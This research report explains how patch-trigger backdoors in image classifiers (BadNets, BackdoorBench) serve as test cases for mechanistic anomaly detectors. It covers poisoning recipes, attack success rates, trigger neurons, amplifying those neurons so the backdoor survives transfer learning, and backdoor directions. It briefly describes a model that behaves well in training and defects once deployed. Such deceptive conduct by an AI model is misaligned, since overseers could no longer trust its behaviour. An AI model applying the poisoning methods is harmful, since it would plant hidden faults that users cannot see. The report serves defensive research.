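# Patch-trigger backdoors as a test of mechanistic anomaly detectors

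## What a mechanistic anomaly detector is asked to do

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging outputs that a model produced by internal processes unlike those it uses on trusted inputs. Researchers often test detectors on image classifiers that have been deliberately given a fault. For *BadNets* (2017), for example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a traffic-sign classifier to mislabel stop signs that had a yellow square on them. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On ordinary photographs, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained without the fault.

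A classifier of this kind is a neural network: a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is its answer. The function works in layers. Layer i takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, aᵢ₋₁, and computes

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where training has set the numbers in wᵢ and bᵢ, and φ is a fixed non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. The entries of aᵢ are the activations, the numbers that the network's internal units output for a given input. An attribution is a score for how much a pixel or an internal feature contributed to one particular output. One way to get it is to replace a unit's activation with its average value and see how far the output moves.

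A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model by someone that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The yellow square is a patch trigger, which replaces a small, localized group of pixels with a fixed pattern. A picture without the trigger is a clean image, and the same picture with the trigger added is a triggered image. The target class is the label that the backdoor makes the model give to triggered images (here, "speed limit"). The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model puts in that class. Gu and colleagues measured a rate of 90.3% for stop signs with the yellow square.

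### The task

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels, 2024) sets up the task with a model, a distribution of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a distribution of untrusted inputs that may include anomalous ones. The detector's builder has the model and a sample of trusted inputs, called the trusted set. The builder may also have untrusted inputs, but no labels showing which are anomalous. With labels, the builder could use ordinary supervised learning to train a second classifier to separate the two groups. Without them, the builder can only characterize how the model normally works and measure how far each new case departs from that.

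*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors with and without access to unlabelled test data. In the online setting, the detector learns from trusted data alone, as it must when even the first failure has to be caught. In the offline setting, it also learns from the unlabelled test data, which suits cases where a few failures are tolerable and people can learn from them. The offline detectors did modestly better.

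In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) give the defender even less information, providing only the trained weights and a trusted set, with no knowledge of the training data or process. For each test input, the defender must decide whether the output came from mechanisms consistent with the trusted set or from mechanisms absent from it. The defender also doesn't know what sort of anomaly to expect. Johnston and colleagues consider this the main difference from backdoor detection, which typically assumes that a rare codeword or pattern in the input causes the anomaly.

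### The diamond in the vault

The motivation for mechanistic anomaly detection comes from a problem about cameras, which Paul Christiano described in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), writing up joint work with Mark Xu. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, works mostly on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs don't reveal it.

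Suppose a diamond sits in a vault with several cameras pointed at it, and a model accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the model to choose security measures, picking those for which it predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond. But the model will predict the same footage whether the diamond stays put, a thief swaps it for a good fake, or someone tampers with the cameras to show a diamond. Checking the prediction against the footage can't distinguish these cases, because the prediction is correct in all three.

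Christiano proposes looking at why the model makes its prediction. The method starts with situations in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and finds an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and the inputs, of why the model predicts a stable diamond there. It then checks whether that explanation still holds on each new input. In Christiano's illustration, the normal explanation is that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the arrangement of atoms changes, and the image stays the same only because the robber built the fake to reflect light in the same way. The normal explanation therefore no longer covers the prediction.

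In general, the detector is given a function f (the model together with some property of its output, such as "the diamond appears safe") and a trusted dataset D on which f varies around its mean E[f]. For a new input x*, it must determine how much of the gap f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much from new ones. Christiano hoped this test would also catch a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and stops once it is in use, because the reasons behind its answers would change at that point.

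### Why backdoors stand in for the vault

The vault problem is hard to study directly because nobody can check a detector's answers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively in natural settings, and that even with such a model, it would be hard to say which outputs came from the abnormal reasoning.

A backdoor removes that difficulty because the experimenter added the trigger and so knows which inputs are anomalous. The experimenter can hide those labels from the detector, then use them to score it. A backdoored model also resembles the vault model, which can predict a diamond for a good reason or a bad one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that can output "airplane" because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it has a checkerboard patch in it. ARC called backdoor detection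 a clean setting for this reason, adding that any strategy for mechanistic anomaly detection ought to be able to handle it and that backdoors are easy to make even in very small models. But Jenner and colleagues warn that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for realistic cases.

But the labels are reliable only if training instilled the backdoor. If it didn't, a triggered image causes nothing unusual for the detector to find. Johnston and colleagues had this problem when they fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name ("Alice") and to use a faulty heuristic when it contained another ("Bob"). Fine-tuning failed to produce this difference in five combinations of model and dataset, and they excluded those from their results.

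The detector's task is also easier than inspecting a model with no suspicious input to examine. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) distinguishes static detection, which means determining whether a model contains a backdoor, from dynamic detection, which means determining whether the current input is triggering one. Patch-trigger tests of anomaly detectors involve dynamic detection, which Christiano expected to be "radically easier".

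### A term without a formal definition

So far this report has used "mechanism", "process" and "reason" without defining them exactly. No formal definition of an anomalous mechanism is generally accepted, and Jenner and colleagues think that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC admitted in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". It still lacked one in 2026, when Christiano returned to run the organization. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that the likely bottleneck is being able to find explanations at all, and he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable.

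An example from number theory shows what a definition would have to capture. The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime: pick a random a smaller than n, compute the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n, and pass n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A prime passes because it is prime, while 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each of its prime factors minus one) all divide 560. Most people would say these are different reasons for the same output, but telling them apart takes a better test, and mathematicians used the Fermat test long before they had one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses such numbers to ask whether two distinct mechanisms could be impossible to tell apart efficiently. In it, Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms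 are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

Backdoors are easier to define than mechanistic anomalies. ARC's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) defines backdoor defense as a game. The attacker picks a function f, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and builds a second function that differs from f on the trigger but on very few other inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. The rules are precise and don't use the word "mechanism", whereas ARC still describes mechanistic anomaly detection as "informally-defined".

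In practice, then, an experiment on patch triggers borrows its definition from the set-up: the triggered images count as anomalous because the experimenter made them so. (Statisticians have a separate use for the phrase. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) a mechanistic anomaly is a data point for which the causal relation between two variables has changed, and no network's internals come into it.)

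### Unusual input, unusual process

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual things. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Xu gave the example of a factory that measures its widgets and throws out any that lie several standard deviations from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for things that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the things themselves are unusual. A model can also handle an unusual thing in the usual way.

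Xu would not want a detector to flag a network for adding two numbers larger than any it has seen, as long as it uses the addition algorithm it learned in training. Xu contrasts this with an AI journalist covering a surprising news event. The detector should not fire if the journalist describes what its cameras show, as it always has, but it should fire if the journalist switches to making the story up. *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that control robots, deals with the same difficulty in a physical setting. An unfamiliar task changes what the robot sees and does even without an attack, while a backdoored robot can make a series of individually plausible movements towards the wrong object.

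How much the distinction matters depends on where new inputs come from. Xu pointed out that if they come from the same distribution as the trusted set, a detector can flag everything absent from that set without raising many false alarms. With a million trusted samples, its false alarm rate should be around one in a million, since anything more common would probably have appeared already. This no longer holds if the distribution shifts. If a model has only processed dates before 2023, a date in 2024 will change something inside it that had always been constant, and a detector that flags every such change will flag this harmless one.

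A detector can also score well for the wrong reason. In the original Alice and Bob data, every normal prompt used one name and every anomalous prompt used the other, so a detector only had to notice the name. Johnston and colleagues then used 16 names of each type and kept the names in the test prompts out of the trusted set. For one detector on one of their models, performance was the same or worse on every dataset except modular addition, and in many cases much worse. Part of the earlier success had apparently come from recognizing the names.

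Patch triggers have the same weakness. No trusted image contains the patch, so a triggered image is itself an unusual input, and a backdoored network also processes it in an unusual way. A detector that responds to the strange pixels and a detector that responds to the backdoor will both give it a high score. Telling them apart requires an experiment in which one kind of oddness is present without the other, such as giving the same patched image to a network that has no backdoor.

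### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors output an anomaly score for each input, and someone then chooses a threshold above which to raise the alarm. Suppose a detector gives these scores to three clean and three triggered images:

| Image | Type | Anomaly score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | clean | 1 |
| B | clean | 3 |
| C | clean | 6 |
| D | triggered | 4 |
| E | triggered | 8 |
| F | triggered | 9 |

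With the threshold at 5, the detector flags C, E and F. Its true positive rate, the share of triggered images it flags, is two out of three. Its false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags, is one out of three. If the threshold is raised to 7, the detector still flags E and F but not the clean image C, so the false positive rate falls to zero and the true positive rate stays the same. If the threshold is lowered to 3.5, the detector flags all three triggered images, but it also flags C again.

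Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers usually report the AUROC, which doesn't. It is the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. The six images make nine pairs of one triggered and one clean image. The triggered image has the higher score in all of them except D against C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that scored images at random would get 0.5 on average, and one that scored every triggered image above every clean one would get 1. AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is also 8/9 here.

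AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if E and F had scored 800 and 900. It also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose one detector ranks a single clean image above all three triggered ones, another ranks a single triggered image below all three clean ones, and neither makes any other mistakes. Each gets three of the nine pairs wrong, for an AUROC of about 0.67. If no false alarms are allowed, the first can't catch any of the triggered images, while the second can catch two.

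## Building the test classifier and checking that the backdoor works

A detector's AUROC means little unless the patch activates a backdoor. Experimenters usually install the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the patch to some of the training images, give those images the label they want the patch to produce, and train the network as usual on the modified and unmodified images together.

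### Patch, labels and poisoning rate

Let x be a clean image, t an image containing the trigger pattern, and m a mask that equals 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 everywhere else. The triggered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The pattern replaces the pixels inside the patch and leaves the rest as they were. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out, the size of the change therefore depends on the image. A white square changes a photograph with a dark corner a lot, and one with a white corner not at all.

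Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, of which 50,000 are for training. Each photograph is 32×32 pixels, so a 3×3 patch covers less than 1% of it. Li and colleagues used a patch of that size with a random pattern. They chose its position at random once and used the same position for every image.

The experimenter also has to choose the false labels. In an all-to-one attack, triggered images from every other class get the same target label. In a one-to-one attack, the trigger changes the label of only one class, for example from stop sign to speed-limit sign. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own false label, often the next class in the list. This is a harder task for the network, because it still has to recognize the original object to give the intended wrong answer, whereas in an all-to-one attack it can ignore the rest of the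 picture once it has found the patch.

The last choice is the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues put their patch on 100 training images from each of the nine non-target classes, or 900 of the 50,000 images (1.8%).

### The BadNets experiments

The recipe comes from Gu and colleagues, who tried it on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, before traffic signs. An unpoisoned network classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so no clean image could set off the backdoor.

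Gu and colleagues ran 90 single-target attacks, one for every way of turning one digit into another. They measured the error on triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error means that the backdoor works. With the single-pixel trigger, this error was at most 0.09%. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell. The all-to-all attack, which shifted every digit to the next one, had an average error of 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean images, compared with 0.50% on clean images for the unpoisoned network. Some attacks worked only after the researchers adjusted training settings such as the step size.

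The triggers for the traffic signs were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The classifier's three classes were stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

| Trigger | Stop signs read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (unpoisoned network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
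| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude from average clean accuracy that all three poisoned networks would pass a validation test. But the last column shows a clear loss of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, with a drop of 12 percentage points for the bomb trigger. Clean accuracy is therefore worth checking for each class.

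### How strong the backdoor turns out

The largest collection of measurements comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*. They put 20 attacks and 32 defences into a common code base and ran 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, using four datasets, four network architectures and five poisoning rates. Their version of the patch attack, which they call BadNets after the original paper, uses a 3×3 white square in the bottom right corner. The target is class 0, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane". Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022), report these results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10:

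| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 50 | 93.61% | 1.23% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.76% | 50.06% |
| 1% | 500 | 93.14% | 74.73% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 92.64% | 88.74% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.32% | 95.03% |

At the lowest poisoning rate there is practically no backdoor. The same network trained without poisoned images has a clean accuracy of 93.65%, so it misclassifies 6.35% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 0.7% of the images from other classes would be classified as airplanes even without a backdoor. Clean accuracy can't reveal the problem, because a network that has failed to learn the backdoor still does very well on clean images.

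The number of poisoned images may matter more than their share. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, Wu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 75.86% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. That rate amounts to more than a thousand poisoned images, compared with 50 for CIFAR-10, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

Patch size also has a large effect. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 64.61% for a single white pixel, 90.23% for a 2×2 square and 97.87% for a 5×5 square. Clean accuracy was also lowest with the single pixel, at 88.81%, compared with 93.24% for the 5×5 square. This is probably because some photographs already have a white pixel in the corner, so the network gets conflicting labels for images with the same corner. A single pixel was enough on MNIST, where the corner was always dark.

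These figures don't carry over to other set-ups. Li and colleagues also used a 3×3 patch and reached an attack success rate of 95.73% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of only 1.8%. But their patch had a random pattern, they trained a slightly different network with a different optimizer, and they counted only images the network classified correctly without the patch. Wu and colleagues also note that attack success often fluctuates a lot when an experiment is repeated with a new random choice of images to poison. When they compared ways of choosing those images, the method mattered more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%. An experimenter who wants a weak backdoor should therefore train several networks and measure the attack success rate of each.

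### Measuring the backdoor

The attack success rate should be measured only on images from outside the target class. If the target class is airplane, a network without a backdoor will also classify most patched airplanes as airplanes, so including them in a CIFAR-10 test would give even that network a success rate of around 10%. It also helps to test a clean control model on patched images, because a patch can also cause misclassifications in a network trained without a backdoor.

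Wu and colleagues also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still puts in their original class. The attack success rate, robust accuracy and the share of triggered images put in some third class add up to 100%. For the 3×3 square at a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate is 95.03% and robust accuracy is 4.67%, so when the backdoor failed, the network nearly always gave the correct answer. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was only 0.33%, and almost a quarter of the triggered images were put in neither the target class nor the right one, which means that the backdoor failed on those images but the network still wasn't behaving normally.

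### Separating trusted images from test images

The images used to fit the detector must not also be used to evaluate it. The detector would probably give them unusually low anomaly scores, which would make its false positive rate look too low. The classifier should not have been trained on these images either. Networks tend to fit their training images more closely than other images, so a detector fitted on training images might give every new image a slightly raised anomaly score, with or without a patch.

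Lyons Keenan and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 test set, which had not been used to train the classifier, into two halves. They gave the detector 5,000 images, half as the trusted set and half for a sampling procedure that their method requires. The other 5,000 served as clean test images, and they added the trigger to copies of the 4,500 that were not airplanes. Because each triggered image is a copy of a clean one, the detector can't succeed by relying on differences in subject matter or picture quality. Li and colleagues gave the defender only ten clean images per class.

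Even with a careful split, a detector can score well just by using the model's predicted label. In an all-to-one attack that always works, the model labels every triggered image "airplane", but only about a tenth of the clean ones. A detector that flagged every image the model labels "airplane" would get an AUROC of about 0.95 (counting ties as half). A detector fitted only on clean images shouldn't learn to single out that label, but one that also learns from the unlabelled test images might, since the model labels more than half of them "airplane". A simple check is to recompute the AUROC after dropping the clean images that the model doesn't label "airplane".

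### When the trigger fails

Suppose that the backdoor works on a share s of the triggered images, and that the model handles the rest just as it handles clean images. An ideal detector would rank the first group above every clean image and do no better than chance on the second. If all the triggered images count as anomalous, its AUROC is

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

With the 74.73% success rate that Wu and colleagues report at 1% poisoning, this comes to 0.87. A detector that responded to the white square rather than to the backdoor could score 1 on the same images. Leaving the failures in therefore penalizes the detector that works as intended.

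Lyons Keenan and colleagues removed such cases from their language-model tests, scoring the detector only on triggered prompts that produced the backdoor response and clean prompts that did not. Removing them is better than relabelling the failures as clean, because a patch may disturb the network's processing without changing its answer. But it can make the test easier by keeping the inputs on which the backdoor acts most strongly. It can also make the test much smaller. In one of their models, early in training, the backdoor worked on only 48% of the triggered prompts. A fair report gives the attack success rate, the number of inputs removed, and the AUROC with and without them.

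A weak backdoor causes a similar problem for the defense effectiveness rating (DER), one of the measures that Wu and colleagues use to compare defences:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success rate) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5, and one that removes the backdoor completely without reducing clean accuracy gets (1 + s)/2, where s is the original attack success rate. For the CIFAR-10 network with 0.1% poisoning, the best possible rating is about 0.506, so a low rating there could mean that the backdoor hardly worked before the defence was applied.

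### Ready-made tests and an audit

Researchers can download backdoored models, each with its poisoned training and test images, from the *BackdoorBench* repository. Those who prefer to train their own can use the repository's script to make white squares of any size and position.

*cupbearer* is a Python library for mechanistic anomaly detection. It gives test tasks and detectors a common interface, so new detectors can run on existing tasks and vice versa. Its worked example trains a small network on MNIST to answer "zero" whenever the top left pixel is white. A detector then learns the network's normal activations from clean images alone and scores a mixture of clean and triggered images. The user can also score images with a different trigger, to check that the detector does not flag them. It would be wise to test first whether this second trigger sets off the backdoor, because Wu and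 colleagues found that one trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor trained with another. The developers say in the *cupbearer* repository that it has "currently not that many" tasks and detectors, and that the packaged version will often be out of date. Ecosyste.ms' *cupbearer* entry, last updated in August 2025, lists the latest code change as January 2025.

Ready-made tests need checking too. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues prepared to test their own detector, which measures how far trusted examples account for a model's output, they found several faults in BackdoorBench's published data:

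- They could not reproduce the attack success rates reported for BadNets, and left that attack out of their evaluation.
- On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the clean accuracy and attack success rate for three attacks, including BadNets, were identical at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1%. They took this to be a data entry error.
- For two other attacks, they could not recover the full set of triggered images, because the download lacked files needed to process them.

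Lyons Keenan and colleagues don't say how far off the BadNets figures were, or why. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that anyone could easily reproduce all their results by running the scripts with the listed settings. That could be true despite the mismatch, since Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the downloaded models and did not retrain them. The BadNets success rates quoted here from Wu and colleagues are reported values, and anyone who builds on them should measure them again first.

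The omission also limits what the audit can show about patches. The audit tested its detector on seven other BackdoorBench attacks. Wu and colleagues classify only one of these, TrojanNN, as having a localized trigger; the other six alter the whole image. For the attacks it kept, the audit confirmed that clean accuracy and attack success on its share of the test images were within one percentage point of the values for the full test set.

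Anyone who distrusts a downloaded model can quickly train a replacement. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in about 20 minutes with an RTX 3090 graphics card.

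## Why a patch stands out inside the network

When an experimenter adds a 3×3 white square to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and labels them "airplane", 5,000 pictures of frogs, trucks and other subjects share the same nine pixels and the same label. Real airplanes differ in shape, colour, angle and background, so a network needs many features to recognize them, but it can recognize the square with one.

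The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. Suppose a picture of a dog scores 9 for "dog" and 1 for "airplane". To change the answer to "airplane", the square has to raise the airplane score by more than 8, and a single unit can do that. If the unit outputs 4 when the square is present and 0 otherwise, and its weight for "airplane" is 3, it adds 12 to the airplane score. The same unit works on a picture of a frog or a truck, and it doesn't change the scores of clean images.

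Training tends to produce units that respond to the square patch because every poisoned image changes the same weights in the same direction, while clean images have less in common and their updates partly cancel out. Hardly any clean image contradicts the rule that a square means "airplane", so little in training weakens it. The units' effect must also be large, since the square has to outweigh everything else in the picture. This makes detection easier, because a triggered image produces a large activation where clean images produce almost none.

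### A model with one neuron

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), Seddik and Seddik work this out exactly for a very small model:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The term w·x is an ordinary linear classifier, and the squared term depends only on how far an input lies along the direction u, which Seddik and Seddik align with the trigger. The clean data form two clouds of points, centred on μ (label +1) and −μ (label −1). The attacker takes a share π of the first cloud, shifts each point by a fixed amount in the trigger direction, and changes its label to −1.

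They then solve for the weights that minimize the average squared error. Without poison, β is exactly zero. With a small share of poison, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, it becomes

β ≈ −π · A² · (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²))

where A is the size of the trigger's shift and S is the distance from the origin to the centre of each cloud, both measured in standard deviations of the noise. So the poison switches on a trigger detector that the clean model lacks. Because β is negative, the detector pushes inputs that lie far along u towards the target class. For a triggered input, u·x is about A, so the push is (β/2)A², which grows as πA⁴. In a purely linear classifier it grows only as πA². Clean accuracy changes only by terms of order π², which is why a test on clean images reveals so little.

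The detector makes a small share of poisoned examples much more effective. If the number of poisoned examples falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to keep the same attack success rate against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the model with the squared term. On simulated data with the statistics of MNIST threes and eights, poisoning 1% of one class gave an attack success rate of 97% with the squared term and 15% without it.

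It is reasonable to assume that u aligns with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let gradient descent choose u as well, its overlap with the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. A bigger limitation is that their trigger is a pattern added along the direction in which the data vary most, whereas a patch replaces a few pixels. The model explains why poisoning builds a detector for a repeated pattern, but not why a patch should be easier to find than other patterns.

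### Learning the shortcut first

If a patch needs only a simple detector, a small network should quickly learn to detect it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* by adding a two-layer side branch to a 16-layer network. The branch ran directly from the image to the final classifier, and the combined network averaged the two branches' predictions. They trained it on CIFAR-10 under five attacks.

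Early in training, the side branch had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main network. After one pass through data poisoned with the BadNets patch, most poisoned images formed a tight cluster in the side branch's features, while the clean images were scattered. In the main network, clean images of the same class clustered together, and the poisoned images were spread out, often near their true classes. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared trigger pattern, which a few neurons can connect to the target label.

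But the main network eventually learns the backdoor too, even with the side branch present. When Zhu and colleagues trained the two together without extra terms to keep them apart, the defence failed, and the BadNets attack succeeded 99.91% of the time. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a network learns first, and it doesn't show that a deep network will confine the finished backdoor to a few units. Wu and colleagues also report that networks usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, but that BadNets is sometimes an exception.

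### Neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues looked for units dedicated to the trigger in two of their backdoored MNIST networks. Both networks had all-to-all backdoors, one triggered by a single pixel and the other by a small pattern. The first layer of each network has 16 filters, each a 5×5 grid of weights that slides across the image and responds where the pixels match it. Gu and colleagues plotted these filters, and in both networks some appeared to be dedicated to the trigger.

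In an all-to-all attack the trigger alone doesn't determine the label, but the networks still developed filters for it, presumably because later layers needed a signal for whether it was present. Gu and colleagues identified these filters only by looking at them, and did not remove them to see whether the backdoor stopped working.

They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network. Signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so no single small grid of weights would match every sticker. Gu and colleagues suggest that the network may build its sticker detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes.

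Activations in the last convolutional layer support that idea. The difference between the average activations on clean and triggered images showed three distinct groups of neurons, which the paper describes as active if and only if the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. This network came from an attack that gave signs with the sticker a random wrong label, so it too developed trigger neurons without a single target class.

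Gu and colleagues then used these neurons to strengthen an attack. In their scenario, a user downloads the American traffic-sign network and adapts it to Swedish signs by retraining its last, fully connected layers, which leaves the trigger neurons in the earlier layers unchanged. The adapted network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the sticker. For a network adapted from an American one without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

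Before handing over the American network, the attacker can multiply the weights leading into the trigger neurons by a factor k:

| Factor k | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Amplifying the neurons 20-fold cut accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%. This is better evidence than the averages because it shows that changing these neurons changes how the network responds to the sticker. But clean accuracy also fell, by 3% according to Gu and colleagues, though their figures give a drop of 6.6 points from the unamplified network, or 4.4 points from the honestly trained one. Clean accuracy should have fallen less if the neurons had stayed inactive on clean images after the change,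 so either they were already slightly active on those images or the larger weights made them active.

### The concentration theorem

In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) give a reason to expect few trigger neurons. They prove that when training makes a backdoor robust to small changes in the input, each gradient step concentrates attribution on a small set of features that encode the trigger.

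The proof considers only the last layer of a network with two classes. Let zᵢ be the activations entering that layer, wᵢ their weights, and c the training label, either +1 or −1. For a triggered image, c is the attacker's label. The attribution of a feature is simply its weight. The loss has the form g(−c⟨z,w⟩), where ⟨z,w⟩ is the weighted sum of the activations and g never decreases, so the loss is low when the sum agrees with the label. Robust training assumes the worst small change to the input, which moves each activation by up to δ in the harmful direction. The expected change in each weight is then proportional to

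Δᵢ = E[g′(δ|w| − c⟨z,w⟩) · (c zᵢ − sgn(wᵢ) δ)]

where |w| is the sum of the absolute weights. For a group of features s, define

γₛ = c · Σ wᵢzᵢ / Σ |wᵢ|

with both sums over the group. This measures how strongly the group supports the label per unit of weight. Averaging the updates over the group gives a change of at most E[g′(…) · (γₛ − δ)]. If γₛ is smaller than δ, the group's weights shrink towards zero. If it is larger, they can grow. With δ = 0.5, for example, a group with a strength of 0.2 gets a factor of −0.3, and one with a strength of 2 gets a factor of +1.5. Weak features fade, and the network comes to rely on the strong ones.

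The argument requires the backdoor to be robust. Sikka and colleagues assume it is, because a real attacker would want a trigger that works under noisy conditions. Ordinary poisoning with a fixed patch doesn't require robustness, which corresponds to setting δ to zero. This removes the penalty on weak features, so the theorem doesn't cover the standard test. The theorem also doesn't specify how small the "small set" is. The derivation never uses the fact that the features encode a trigger, so it would apply equally to the features of a dog in any robustly trained classifier. It gives a reason to expect sparse features in general, including those of a backdoor.

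Their experiments support this more directly. They ranked neurons in the second-to-last layer by attribution towards a possible target class, then set them one after another to twice the highest activation in that layer. In a backdoored network, accuracy on clean images collapsed after a few neurons were changed, whereas in a clean network it declined gradually.

Sikka and colleagues found that these neurons also responded to ordinary parts of clean images, and used this to find them without any triggered images. Gu and colleagues had reported neurons that fired "if and only if" the trigger was present, although the two teams studied different networks and different layers. A detector may therefore have to check for unusually strong activation, or for an unusual combination of active neurons, since there may be no neuron that only the trigger activates.

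Localized triggers were easier to detect. When Sikka and colleagues used this effect to sort whole networks into backdoored and clean, the AUROC was 0.83 for polygons pasted onto traffic signs and 0.65 for photo filters that altered the entire picture. The AUROC also rose with the number of classes the trigger had to override, from 0.55 for one class to 0.63 for two and 0.95 for all of them. When a trigger works on only one class, the network has to combine it with evidence of that class.

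### The backdoor direction

A network can also represent a trigger in a combination of many neurons that each change only a little. Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) searched for such a direction in a newer type of image classifier.

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square tiles and represents each tile by a list of numbers called a token. An additional summary token collects information from the others, and the network reads its answer from that token. The models in the study have 12 blocks, each of which moves information between tokens and adds its results to them. To find the backdoor direction at layer l, Karayalçin and colleagues took pairs consisting of a clean image x and the same image with the trigger, x′, and averaged the difference in activations:

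rₗ = average of [aₗ(x′) − aₗ(x)]

Both images in a pair show the same object, so most of the object's contribution cancels out. One version is computed from the summary token and another from all the tokens together.

If rₗ represents the trigger, adding it to the activations of a clean image should set off the backdoor, and subtracting it from those of a triggered image should restore the right answer. They also removed the direction from the network permanently, by changing each weight matrix W that writes to the tokens:

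W_new = W − r rᵀW

The vector r is the direction scaled to length 1. The change removes the part along r from every output of W, so the layer can no longer output anything in that direction. For each network, r comes from the layer where the effect of adding and subtracting the direction jumped the most.

The averages below cover 33 networks downloaded from BackdoorBench, each with an original attack success rate of at least 90%. The attacks include both patch triggers and triggers spread over the image.

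| Change | What was measured | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add direction, all tokens | Clean images put in the target class | – | 93.7% |
| Add direction, summary token | Clean images put in the target class | – | 67.6% |
| Subtract direction, all tokens | Triggered images put in their original class | 2.1% | 53.8% |
| Subtract direction, summary token | Triggered images put in their original class | 2.1% | 21.3% |
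| Remove direction from weights | Attack success rate | 97.7% | 6.7% |
| Remove direction from weights | Triggered images put in their original class | 2.1% | 64.7% |
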